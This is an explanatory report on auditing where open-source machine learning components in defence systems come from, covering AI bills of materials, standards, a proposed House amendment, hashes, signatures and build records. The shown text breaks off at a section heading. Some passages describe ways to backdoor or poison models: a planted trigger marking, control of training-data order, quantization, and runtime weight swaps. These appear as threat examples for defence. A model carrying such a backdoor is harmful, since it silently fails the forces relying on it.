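# Provenance Auditing and Security Review of Open-Source Machine Learning Components in Defence Systems

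## How open-source machine learning enters defence systems

In machine learning, a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use it to pick out vehicles in drone footage, steer drones after the radio link fails, and sift intercepted text. Defence contractors, like commercial firms, build almost all of this software on code, trained models and data that companies, universities and volunteers have published online for anyone to use.

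Whoever buys or runs such a system therefore needs to check its outside parts. Provenance auditing means finding out where those parts came from and who has changed them since. Security review means checking that they are safe to run. Neither is easy for ordinary software, and both are harder for trained models.

### Libraries, models and weights

A library is ready-made code that other programs call on. The big machine learning libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, contain the routines for loading data, defining a model and training it, so a developer can do in a few lines what would otherwise take months. Lohn (2021), in *Poison in the Well*, gives the example of Google Translate. Its engineers found in 2016 that switching to neural networks, the family of models behind most current AI, would cut their code from 500,000 lines to 500; those 500 lines call on TensorFlow, which has 2.5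 million lines.

A model is what training produces. An object detector takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and gives out boxes with labels such as "truck". The numbers it multiplies by are its weights: a few million of them in a small detector, many billions in a large language model. Training usually begins with random weights. The training program runs the model on a labelled picture, measures the error and adjusts each weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

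*new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the error grows with that weight)*

It then does the same with the next picture, and goes through the whole dataset many times. Nobody picks the individual weights or can say what most of them are for.

Fine-tuning applies the same rule but starts from weights that someone else has already trained. A detector trained on millions of street scenes already responds to edges, wheels and windscreens, so a few thousand pictures of armoured vehicles may be enough to adapt it. Developers call the starting point a pretrained model, or the base model of whatever they make from it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) observes that training from scratch takes so many resources that only a few organisations do it, and everyone else starts from the models those few release.

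Many of these models are "open", but the word means less for a model than for code. Anyone can read an open-source program's code and usually rebuild the program from it. An open-weight model is a downloadable file of numbers, and its publisher may withhold the training data, the training code or both. Dahlgren (2024), in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, describes practices ranging from publishing a white paper with basic technical information to releasing weights, data and code together, and counts a model as open once its weights are widely available. By that definition, an open model is more like a compiled program than source code, because users can run it without necessarily having the data and code used to make it.

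Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish components whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained models, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. This difference would remain even with full release.

### A detector for a reconnaissance drone

In a notional example, a reconnaissance drone has to find vehicles in its own video. A company publishes a general-purpose object detector on a public hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models; Hugging Face is the main one. A subcontractor downloads this base model and fine-tunes it on aerial pictures of military vehicles. It then converts the result to another file format because the drone's small computer and the subcontractor's machines use different inference engines, the programs that run trained models. The prime contractor, which holds the main contract with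 the defence ministry, installs the converted file.

The prime contractor has taken delivery of one file. This is what comes with it:

| Inherited part | Who made it | Who knows what |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and labels behind the base model | Photographers, web scrapers, annotators | The publisher knows which datasets it used, but seldom who took or labelled each picture. The subcontractor knows what the download page states. |
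| Training code and settings for the base model | The publisher's staff, on top of public libraries | Only the publisher knows, and only if it kept a record. |
| Base model weights | The publisher | The publisher knows how it trained them. The hub knows which account uploaded the file, and when. |
| Fine-tuning pictures and labels | The armed forces, the subcontractor and its annotators | The subcontractor knows them in detail. The prime contractor knows what the contract asked for. |
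| Libraries on the subcontractor's machines | Thousands of outside contributors | The subcontractor knows the ones it chose. Others came along automatically, and it may never have listed them. |
| Conversion tool | A chip maker or an open-source project | The subcontractor knows the version and settings, if it noted them. |
| Inference engine and drivers on the drone | A chip maker and open-source contributors | The prime contractor knows the versions. It can read the source code of some of them. |
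| Converted model file | The subcontractor | The prime contractor can test it. For its history it has the delivery papers. |

The company responsible for the drone knows the least about the model inside it, and it cannot always learn more later by asking harder questions. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an engineer can in principle regenerate a compiled program's lost build log by building the program again. But two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, so the records made at the time are the only authoritative account of how a model was produced.

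Conversion makes a model's provenance even harder to trace. It often includes quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the model runs faster and uses less memory. Rounding can change the model's accuracy, but people tend to keep using the old name.

### Documented military uses

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, March 2025), by Kateryna Bondar, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly build on open-source computer vision frameworks and existing models to save time and money, especially for drones they expect to lose. They train small models on small datasets, and the military authorities let companies use selected parts of the defence ministry's data inside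 a protected environment. The result, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025), is a publicly available model with additional training on classified data. This secrecy protects the fine-tuning data but does not establish the base model's provenance.

Russian developers similarly adapt open-weight language models for government and military applications instead of trying to train large models from scratch, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. These include the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. The study draws on policy documents, press reports, Telegram channels and interviews, so it is stronger evidence of the general strategy than of what any one system runs.

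The evidence is weaker for object detectors. In *开源软件+商用硬件，成就俄乌战场“AI无人机”* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade newspaper China Aviation News (中国航空报), Zheng Yuhang writes that the newer drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine rely mainly on lightweight open-source detectors such as YOLO, running on commercial boards from Nvidia, Raspberry Pi and others. Much of the article's evidence is press coverage and photographs of wreckage, and a photograph can identify a circuit board but not the model it ran.

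Dahlgren's American examples are about the code around the models. F-16 fighters with AI on board run Kubernetes, an open-source system for managing software, and Navy warships use operating systems derived from Linux.

### How many parts there are

The drone table has a single row for libraries, but that row contains most of the parts. Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have measured how many such parts there can be. They listed the roles that software has to fill in a complete AI system, from collecting data through training to serving answers, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each role, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. They then checked that every role had at least one project and pinned each project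 to a released version. The final list had 48 projects.

Next they ran the package managers, which fetch a library together with everything it needs. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following those dependencies to the end gives 11,508 packages, most of them transitive dependencies, which are present only because some other component needs them. The projects, which a builder chooses deliberately, contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages that come with them contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

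The stack is a plausible full set of tools, not a random sample of products, and 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to shared infrastructure, such as the software that manages clusters of servers. A small drone with a single onboard computer would need little of it. But the base model's publisher and the subcontractor both use tools of this sort, and an attacker who controls one of them may be able to alter the model before it ships. In other respects the count is too low, because the researchers did not trace the further dependencies of C and C++ components, left out graphics drivers that load at run time, and counted only code, not datasets or weights.

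### What provenance is, and what it is not

A component's provenance is the record of who made it, from what and how, and who has changed it. In a guide to supply chain risk from about 2022, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) wrote that to judge whether a model is trustworthy, an assessor needs to know how its makers trained it, on what data, and who had access to it. Lineage is the part of provenance that records which models and datasets a model descends from. The drone detector's lineage includes the base model, the datasets behind it and the subcontractor's aerial pictures. The name of the engineer who ran the conversion is part of its provenance but not its lineage. One attempt to record this information is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's parts and origins.

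Integrity, authenticity, security and quality are easy to mistake for provenance. A file has integrity if it has not changed since a stated point, and authenticity if it comes from the party named as its source. A component is secure if an attacker cannot use it to do harm, and is of good quality if it does its job well. A component can have some of these properties and lack others.

Suppose an employee of the publisher plants a backdoor in the base model before release, so that the detector ignores any vehicle with a certain marking on its roof. The subcontractor downloads the file with the publisher's valid signature. The file is authentic and unaltered since release, but it is still dangerous. Eight national agencies, including the US National Security Agency, warn in joint guidance from March 2026 (NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*) that hashes and signatures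 check data against its source but don't cover anything that happened before publication.

Something similar has already happened in ordinary software. Lohn describes Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, whose tired volunteer author handed it over to another volunteer. The new maintainer promptly added code to steal Bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. This code was in the genuine release, so everyone who updated received it. A good provenance record would have included the change of maintainer, but not the new maintainer's intentions.

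Suppose the subcontractor finds a detector of unknown provenance on an old server. The detector is secure and passes every test, but if somebody later reports a problem in a public dataset, the subcontractor cannot tell whether the detector is affected. A similar problem arose in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory identified child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train several image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate this, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

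A model with a fully documented history can still perform poorly. If a subcontractor documents every step of building a vehicle detector but trains it only on summer pictures, the detector will probably miss vehicles in snow, though someone reading the record could predict this.

### The case for open components, and the case against

The simplest argument for using open-source machine learning in defence systems is cost, and Ukraine's experience supports it. Few defence contractors could afford to train a large base model, and none would want to write their own replacement for PyTorch.

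Dahlgren puts more weight on independence from any one vendor. A model in a military system will need retuning as conditions change, and only someone with the weights can do that. Dahlgren compares weights to the technical data a mechanic needs to service an aircraft. The US Army valued such data enough to reject a bid for its new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower than the winning one, because the bid did not fully meet its requirements for open, modular design. With open weights, several firms can compete to maintain the same model. The programme can also keep a copy of the exact version it tested, on its own machines, where a provider cannot change or withdraw it.

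Dependence on a provider is a current problem. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the US Defense Department was about to complete a fast-tracked move of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, whose models are closed. The department was able to switch, but it had to do so in a hurry.

The argument from inspection is weaker. Dahlgren suggests that open weights, like open code, might let more people find vulnerabilities, but that helps only if people actually look. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, the encryption tool behind much of the web, yet it contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed for years. When researchers announced the flaw in 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable, according to Lohn. Weights also reveal much less than code when read directly. Open weights do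 let defence users test a model without limit or supervision, on a closed network and with classified pictures, which is probably worth more to them than inspection.

One risk of open-source components is the number of strangers who contribute to them. Almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face's code by 2021, when Lohn judged it virtually impossible for the builder of a machine learning system to identify everyone who had shaped its components. Attackers can also spread code without joining a project. In 2016 an undergraduate uploaded packages with names similar to those of popular ones, waited for people to mistype, and got code onto 23 US government accounts and two military ones. According to the joint guidance from the eight agencies, a published AI library installed cryptocurrency mining malware on its users' machines in 2024.

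Closed products have the same problem, though it is less visible. Attackers broke into Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and altered the code of its firewalls, and the company did not notice for several years. A closed supplier limits who can contribute and gives the customer someone to hold responsible. But open-source code makes up a large share of closed products too, so a programme that buys them may still rely on code from the same unknown contributors, without having a list of them.

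The argument is now commercial too. In *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*, Kelley (2026) reported in July on the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want to protect access to open models. Their support is evidence of how much business now depends on these models, but not much evidence of whether they are safe in a weapon. Dahlgren called the evidence that open models benefit defence preliminary, and recommended in 2024 that the Defense Department start collecting data on where its systems use them.

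## Software and AI bills of materials

A defence programme has to know which third-party components it uses before it can check where they came from. For ordinary software, the usual tool is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models, datasets and training. AIBOMs are newer and harder to complete, partly because much of the information they require was never recorded.

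### What an SBOM records

The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency and 16 other bodies, nearly all of them foreign. It lists eight fields for each component: name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, relationship to other components, a hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), and the algorithm that produced the hash. A typical identifier is pkg:pypi/numpy@1.26.4, for version 1.26.4 of the NumPy library on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when, and with which tool.

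The list should include transitive dependencies. The first version of the baseline, from 2021, required only top-level ones because the tools of the time could do little more. Such a list would have left out most of the 11,508 packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted in the AI stack.

Under the new baseline, an author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. This distinction helps a defence customer, who can press a supplier for withheld information but may have to investigate or choose another component if the supplier doesn't know.

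### How a tool generates one

A tool can draw up the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs.

Before the build, an SBOM tool reads the files in which developers declare the libraries they need. This is quick, but a declaration often allows a range of versions, such as "NumPy 1.20 or later", so it doesn't show which one ends up in the product. During the build, the tool can record exactly what the package manager downloads and hash each file. After the build, it has only the finished program, so it looks for version labels and code that matches known libraries. This is the only option for a customer without the source code, but it may miss a library that someone has altered. Two SBOMs for the same program can therefore differ even if both were prepared honestly, which is why CISA asks authors to state when in the process they generated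 theirs.

None of this works well on a trained model. On the drone's computer, a tool would find the inference engine and its libraries, and could hash the model file. It would not find the training library, which stayed on the subcontractor's machines. It might not list the model either, because CISA counts AI systems as components but lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code, which arguably include model weights.

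### What an AIBOM adds

An AIBOM records what shaped a model, including its base model, the datasets used for training and fine-tuning, and training settings such as the step size and the number of passes through the data. It also lists the licences and file hashes of the models and datasets.

Most of these entries are harder to generate than those in an SBOM. A tool can find NumPy by inspecting a program that contains it. But a model doesn't contain its training dataset, and someone who has only the weights usually can't work out which pictures were used to train it. To record the dataset reliably, a tool has to run on the training machine during training. A base model from a public hub was trained on another company's machine, perhaps years ago.

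### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most bills of materials use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both began as formats for ordinary software. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) states that organisations tend to prefer SPDX for licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities and automating security checks.

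An open working group extended SPDX to AI. The group met 82 times between 2021 and May 2024, considered 103 candidate fields, and kept 20 for models and 18 for datasets. These fields make up the AI and Dataset profiles of SPDX 3.0, which came out in April 2024. CycloneDX puts most of the same information into a model card, a structured summary inside the model's entry.

| What to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
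|---|---|---|
| The model | An "AI package" | A component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Its base model | A "descendant of" link between two separate entries | A list of ancestors inside the model's own entry |
| Training data | A dataset entry with its own profile and a "trained on" link from the model | A component of type "data", to which the model card refers |
| Training settings | A list of named settings, plus free text about the training | Fields for learning approach, task and architecture; other settings go under general properties |
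| Inputs and outputs | No dedicated field | A list of each in the model card |
| Test results | Metrics and decision thresholds | Metrics, with the part of the data they apply to and confidence intervals |
| Risks | A safety risk level and a text on limitations | Texts on limitations, trade-offs, ethics and fairness |
| Action without a human | A field for whether the system can decide or act without human involvement | No dedicated field |

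For provenance, the rows on base models and training data matter most. SPDX keeps each model and dataset as a separate entry, so a software tool can start from a bad dataset and follow the links to every model that used it. In CycloneDX, the tool may have to search each model's ancestor list in turn. Software can do this easily, so a defence programme probably shouldn't choose its format based on this difference, which matters far less than whether anyone has the information to record.

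### The G7 minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA and its counterparts in Germany, Italy, France, Canada, Britain and Japan, published a list of minimum elements for AI. They come on top of those for ordinary software, and the group sorts them into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The bill of materials itself: author, signature, tool, date, and which components include or derive from others |
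| System | 9 | Producer, components, data flows, intended application |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, architecture, training method, licence, and a description that includes limitations and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Content, origin, hash, licence, and sensitivity, including any national security data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software that the system needs to run, and a link to a hardware list |
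| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security policy, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Robustness, and operating measures such as uptime |

The working group writes that the 50 elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation, though laws in some countries may already require some of the same information.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a minimum standard. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too vague for different companies to fill in consistently.

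The criticism of vagueness seems fair. Lineage, for instance, shares one element with the model's capabilities and known weaknesses, so a supplier could satisfy it with a paragraph of prose that no program can parse. The metadata cluster has a better place for lineage, a field recording that one component derives from another. The working group also considered an element for a system's degree of autonomy, which would matter a good deal in a weapon, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy elsewhere, for example through safety requirements.

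### An AIBOM for the drone detector

Here is a short AIBOM that the subcontractor might hand over with the converted detector. The names and figures are fictional. The last column gives the basis for each entry.

| Entry | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Author and date | Subcontractor, 12 October 2026, after conversion | Supplier's word |
| Model name and version | Vehicle Detector 2.3 | Supplier's word |
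| Hash of the delivered file | 9f2c…e41a | A tool can observe it |
| Weights | 11.2 million, 8 bits each | A tool can observe it |
| Inference engine | Version 4.1, with 37 libraries | A tool can observe it |
| Base model | Street Detector 1.0, hash 41b7…0c9d | Supplier's word |
| Licence of the base model | Apache 2.0 | A tool can read the licence; the publisher's right to grant it rests on the publisher's word |
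| Fine-tuning data | 6,400 aerial pictures, hash c803…77ab, classified | A tool can count and hash the pictures; that the training used them is the supplier's word, unless a tool logged it |
| Fine-tuning settings | 40 passes, step size 0.001 | A tool can observe them during training; afterwards, supplier's word |
| Conversion | From 32 to 8 bits, converter 2.0 | A tool can observe it during conversion; afterwards, supplier's word |
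| Training data of the base model | "Street scenes from public sources" | Publisher's word, which the supplier repeats |
| People who took and labelled those pictures | Unknown | Nobody can fill it in |
| Order in which the base model's training used them | Unknown | Nobody can fill it in |

A tool can use the hashes to confirm that the subcontractor has a file with the hash 41b7…0c9d and that the drone carries a file with the hash 9f2c…e41a. The hashes can't show that one model came from the other, because any change to a file, however small, produces an unrelated hash. The entry that matters most for lineage therefore depends on the subcontractor's own statement, unless a tool recorded the fine-tuning or someone compares the weights to test for an undeclared base model.

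The last two rows would stay empty even with a fully cooperative supplier, because the publisher didn't keep the records.

For information about the base model, the subcontractor depends on what the publisher wrote on the download page. The design of SPDX indirectly indicates how much a user can expect to find there. Rajbahadur and colleagues explain that the working group put adoption ahead of completeness, and made a field compulsory only if real projects were likely to have the information. Five of the 20 fields for models met this condition, covering the supplier, version, release date, download location and purpose. An AIBOM can therefore satisfy SPDX without naming a base model or any dataset.

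Rajbahadur and colleagues also evaluated the format through ten interviews and a case study at a multinational company. The format covered the company's legal and ethical checklists and could generate parts of a model card, but it allowed only partial automation for third-party AI. People who helped design the standard ran this evaluation, so the results are more likely to be too favourable than too critical.

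Tools that check an AIBOM have a similar limit. A proposal for one open-source scoring tool, GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, would check whether a CycloneDX file has the required entries for models and datasets, so a dataset described only as "street scenes from public sources" would presumably pass.

### The US Army's attempt

The US Army wanted AIBOMs early. AFCEA's *U.S. Army Is Considering AI Bill of Materials* describes a meeting in Philadelphia where Young Bang, then a senior acquisition official, discussed the idea with AI companies. In November 2023 the Army office that buys intelligence and electronic warfare sensors formally asked industry how to produce AIBOMs automatically for Project Linchpin, a pipeline for developing AI for its sensor programmes. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), an AIBOM was to cover a model's software supply chain, details of the model itself and the lineage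 of its training data, and the Army thought it viable only if tools could extract this information automatically.

The security firm Trail of Bits made its answer public in February 2024, with a summary in Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024). The full reply, by Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, in *Trail of Bits’s Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, supports the idea but warns the Army against treating a model as just another software component. Their main complaint is that a static list misses much of what can go wrong:

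- An attacker who controls only the order in which training uses the data may be able to corrupt the model. The dataset, and its hash, would be exactly as listed.
- Some models contain custom code, which is a place to hide malicious instructions.
- An attacker may be able to replace the weights while the system is running, after everyone has finished checking the file.
- Quantization, the rounding step in the drone detector's conversion, can be a route for a backdoor.

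The Army's proposed list also left out specialised hardware, such as graphics processors, and models that a program accesses over the internet from a provider. Brown and colleagues recommended adding a hardware list and details of how people labelled the data and how it changed at each step. They wanted tools to collect this information at every stage of the pipeline, from gathering data to converting the model, because nobody can reconstruct it all at the end.

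They considered the cost of writing an AIBOM by hand prohibitive for all but trivial systems, because outside model and data suppliers hold much of the knowledge. Developing good automatic tools would cost an estimated $2 million to $4 million, and a database of model weaknesses for the tools to check against would cost about the same. The firm builds such tools, so it stood to gain if the Army paid for them, but the figures are modest.

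The companies' objections were more about secrecy than method. Later in 2024, Breaking Defense reported that the Army had abandoned the AIBOM after an industry outcry over intellectual property. Bang insisted that the Army had never meant to reverse engineer anyone's algorithms and proposed a shorter summary card, which he compared to "a baseball card". Its contents were still vague. If the card omits the datasets and the base model, it will protect suppliers' secrets but remove most of the provenance information.

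Although the U.S. Army settled for a summary of the AI, it still asked for a detailed inventory of ordinary software. Its *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024) directs programme offices to collect SBOMs for the software the policy covers, analyse them and keep monitoring them.

### The House amendment

In June 2026 Representative Bynum of Oregon proposed a much stricter requirement than the Army's original idea. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar the Defense Department from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first submits an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

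The contractor would have to state each model's supplier, origin, lineage, licence and an integrity reference, such as a hash. It would also have to state each dataset's creator, country of origin and processing history, among other details. The amendment also covers transitive dependencies, hardware, cloud regions, the permissions of AI agents, and a history of who changed which component, when and why.

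This would close many of the gaps in a plain SBOM, but it would be very hard to obey. The text makes no allowance for entries that a contractor can't fill in, and the drone's subcontractor doesn't know who created the pictures used to train its base model. Read literally, the rule could exclude most open-weight models whose publishers withhold their training data, and many closed models. The text also doesn't require anyone to check the entries, so a contractor who would otherwise lose the contract has a reason to make up a plausible answer. Letting contractors mark a field "unknown", as CISA does, would be an easy fix.

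The amendment was a proposed addition to the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, and is not law. Filing it did not guarantee a vote, because the House Rules Committee selected which amendments members could offer. Whether the House adopted it remains unconfirmed.

The House passed the bill on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed 50 to 46 a week earlier, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions that day and had not settled all their differences. Both chambers still had to pass the same text, and the president had to sign it.

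It is also unconfirmed whether the negotiated bill contains an AIBOM requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme (section 234) for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools might help a contractor compile an AIBOM, but the pilot does not require contractors to produce one.

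### Whether a list makes a system safer

The argument for keeping a bill of materials is that people can use it to respond faster when something goes wrong. If researchers announce a flaw in one version of an inference engine, a programme with good SBOMs can search them, find the affected drones and start patching the same day. A programme without them has to inspect its systems one at a time. CISA believes the gain in response time is significant, though it gives no figure. AIBOMs could help in the same way with flawed data by recording which models were trained on a dataset, a link that was missing for LAION-5B.

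Friedman and Leiserson add the economic argument that customers who can see where a model's data came from can refuse badly sourced models, which gives suppliers a reason to take more care. This is plausible for a customer as large as a defence ministry, but both arguments depend on the entries being true.

Unverified entries are probably the most damaging problem, because a wrong list can be worse than none. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect a system if the system's SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. If the supplier forgot to list that component, the programme will not investigate when it should. The usual reply is that a signature ties a supplier to its claims and that customers can run their own analysis on the finished program. That is a decent answer for libraries but a poor one for a model's training data, because the customer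 has little to compare the claim with, and an honest supplier may be repeating a publisher's mistake.

Cost is easier to deal with. A few million dollars for tools is little compared with a defence bill that would authorise $1.141 trillion. But tools can't supply information that a publisher won't share, and an unclear requirement could lead companies to spend heavily on data that doesn't help anyone manage risk. Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a small set of fields that companies can already fill in consistently, and adding more later. Given what happened to the Army's version, this also seems the most likely way to get suppliers to agree.

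Disclosure to an adversary is a more serious worry in defence than elsewhere. Anyone who steals the drone's AIBOM learns which version of the inference engine to attack. They also learn the name of the base model, which they can download and use to test camouflage that might fool the detector too. Restricting access helps, and CISA allows it. The House amendment calls for strict access controls and centralised repositories, though a central store of every contractor's AIBOM would be a very attractive target. Secrecy also has limits because armies lose drones, and an enemy who recovers one can examine the software directly.

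Even if nobody reads a software bill of materials, as some complain, programs can match its entries against public databases of known vulnerabilities every day. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an AIBOM isn't sufficient unless users connect it to such tools, but models have much less to be matched against. Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the existing databases mostly collected incidents involving AI, without a firm definition of what counts as a vulnerability in a model. According to MeriTalk, the House's version of the defence bill has a provision on AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which may eventually help. Without a better database, the model entries in an AIBOM are useful mainly when someone announces a problem with a particular base model or dataset and a person at the programme thinks to search for its name.

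## Hashes, signatures and build records

Customers have to trust the supplier for most of what is in the drone detector's AIBOM, but cryptography can let them check some of it themselves. A hash shows whether a file has changed, a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed it, and a build attestation records the source code and process that produced it.

### Hashes

SHA-256, the most common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one.

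To check the base model, the subcontractor hashes the downloaded file and compares the result with the hash the publisher announced. If the two match, the file has not changed since the publisher hashed it. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other.

Developers are safer if they record the hash of each library when they test it. The installer then rejects any file with a different hash, whatever its name and version. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends keeping these hashes in a lock file, and warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't create one, because it records only names and versions.

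### Signatures

A signature deals with the question of where the hash came from. The publisher makes two matching keys, keeps one private and gives the other to everybody. In RSA, a long-established method, the keys are numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The publisher signs by raising the hash to the power of the private key and keeping the remainder after division by 33:

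*signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16*

Anyone can check the signature with the public key:

*16³ mod 33 = 4*

The result equals the hash, so whoever signed must have had the private key. An attacker who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers with 600 digits or more. Real signatures also pad the hash before signing it.

The customer still has to get the right public key, and the publisher has to keep the private key safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids the long-lived key. The signer's computer makes a new pair of keys, and the signer logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the public key to this account. The computer signs the file, records the signature in a public log and deletes the private key.

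Sigstore's log is hard to falsify because it is a tree of hashes. Sigstore hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. Altering an old entry changes this top hash, which outsiders can compare with earlier copies. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. Someone who steals a publisher's account can still sign malware, but the signature will appear in the public log, where the publisher may notice it.

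Models need one more step because they usually consist of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The signing tool hashes every file, including weights and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest, so one signature covers the whole model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the same procedure, in which each manifest entry gives a file's path and hash.

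The signature is useful, but it does not cover how the model was trained. The format's developers planned to add information about training data sources and hardware later. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study of Hugging Face that found signatures rare and provenance information widely incomplete.

### Build attestations

A signature on a finished program doesn't help if an attacker altered the program before the publisher signed it, and neither does a bill of materials. Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of 76 defences for ordinary software, that a compromised build machine can inject malicious code without changing the list of dependencies.

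A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. It contains the file's hash, the exact version of the source code, the build instructions and the identity of the machine or service that ran them. The customer checks the signature, checks that the hash matches the file, and then compares the source and build process with the expected ones. The last check is easy to neglect, but it is needed because a program built from an attacker's copy of the source code can still have an attestation with a valid signature and a matching hash.

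The in-toto framework extends this to a chain of steps. The project owner signs a plan listing the steps, their order and who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files. If somebody swaps the drone detector between fine-tuning and conversion, the hash of the file entering conversion will not match the hash recorded after fine-tuning. Sigstore's signing tool, Cosign, can attach in-toto attestations and SBOMs to a release.

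SLSA (pronounced "salsa") is a set of guidelines that grades these records. The levels below come from SLSA's *Build* track:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | The build platform automatically records how it built the package | Catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version. The record is trivial to forge. |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
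| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Prevents most tampering during the build, including by insiders |

The SolarWinds attack, which reached several US government departments in 2020, shows why the top level is stricter. Attackers planted a program on the company's build system that inserted malicious code during each build, so a signature on the output would have been genuine. SLSA (2025) added a second track in November 2025 covering how a project writes, reviews and manages its source code.

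Even at its top level, SLSA does not cover code quality or malicious producers. A package's level also does not apply to its dependencies, so a level 3 program may contain level 0 libraries.

### Checks on a classified network

A computer on a classified network can verify a signature even though it can't look up a certificate or search Sigstore's public log. The calculation needs only the file, the signature and the right public key, and people can carry all three in.

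Typically, staff download the component on an internet-connected machine and check its signature and attestations. They then move everything to the isolated network on a disc or through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. A machine on that network hashes the files again and verifies the signatures with public keys that an administrator installed beforehand. It then adds the programme's own signature, so other machines on the network need to trust only one key.

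Sigstore signatures can work this way too. The signature file can include the certificate and proof of the log entry, which the inside machine checks against a stored copy of Sigstore's public keys. An organisation can also run a private Sigstore or use its existing keys. Maruseac and colleagues designed the model signing format to work with either.

Security warnings are harder to bring into a closed network than files. If a publisher's signing key leaks, the network will keep accepting signatures made with it until someone brings in the warning. The LiteLLM project, whose open-source tool connects programs to more than a hundred language models, had to replace a signing key on 23 October 2026 after an attack. An isolated customer who missed this would have rejected genuine new releases signed with the replacement.

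The delay has an advantage, though. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", in which the installer ignores any package newer than, say, three days, because people often find malware within hours. A classified network that imports software once a month already has a long cooldown, but it also gets security fixes late unless someone brings in urgent ones separately.

### Why a model's hash reveals so little

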